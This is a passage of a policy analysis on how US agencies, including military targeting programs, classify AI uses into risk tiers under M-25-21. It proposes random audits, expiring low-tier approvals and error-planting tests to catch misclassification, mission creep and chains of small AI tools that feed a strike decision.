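The people who sort uses into risk tiers often benefit from choosing a low one, because a company saves money and an agency gets its tool sooner. Under both American frameworks, the chief AI officer has had to promote AI and remove barriers to it while policing its risks and granting waivers. The Federation of American Scientists, comparing the Biden and Trump rules for civilian agencies, warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection for the people AI affects most.

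Defenders can reply that insiders know the use best, and that an outside office would take months to learn what a targeting cell does. M-25-21 also makes it harder to choose a low tier quietly. If an official decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, the official must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision where the law allows.

Random audits would add a check without much work. If 5 percent of lower-tier uses were misclassified, an auditor who examined 60 of them at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditor would need a security clearance and the power to move a use into the higher tier. For targeting tools, the department could avoid arguing over the tier by adding "nominating, ranking or describing targets" to the presumed list.

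### Uses that change after sorting

Because of mission creep, a tier assigned in January may be wrong by June.

Officials who write these schemes know that a tool's use can change after it has been evaluated. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" includes changes to the context, scope or purpose of a use that make earlier evaluations misleading. The 2024 framework required periodic human reviews to look for such changes. But these duties mostly applied to AI that was already in the high-impact tier. A summary tool in the lower tier had no scheduled monitoring, so the agency was less likely to notice if its use changed enough to belong in the high-impact tier.

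Making every low-tier approval expire after a year would help, because the office would have to describe the current use to renew it. With 950 low-tier uses and an hour for each renewal, this would take about half a staff-year. A change that began the day after a renewal would still go unnoticed until the next one, so the department would also need the usage logs and the checks on new connections, which could detect mission creep sooner.

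### Many small inputs to one decision

Several AI tools can influence one strike while each looks too minor for the top tier. One program transcribes a call, a second translates it, a third summarizes the conversation, a fourth links the speaker to a house, and a fifth ranks the house. An office could easily use the footnote in M-25-21 to argue that only the ranking is a principal basis for the officer's decision, although the phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one.

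The draft EU guidelines deal with this by classifying the combined system, and section 1533 could do so through its reference to ultimate use. The familiar objection is that maps and email also contribute to strikes, and if everything that contributes to a strike goes in the top tier, sorting systems into tiers no longer saves effort.

The department could avoid this by starting from the decision to approve a strike. One official would list every AI output that can reach the approving officer, and testers would plant errors in each to see which ones reach an approved target. If none of 300 planted mistranslations did, the department would have reasonable evidence for testing the translator less. If even a few did, the translator would belong in the same tier as the program that ranks targets.
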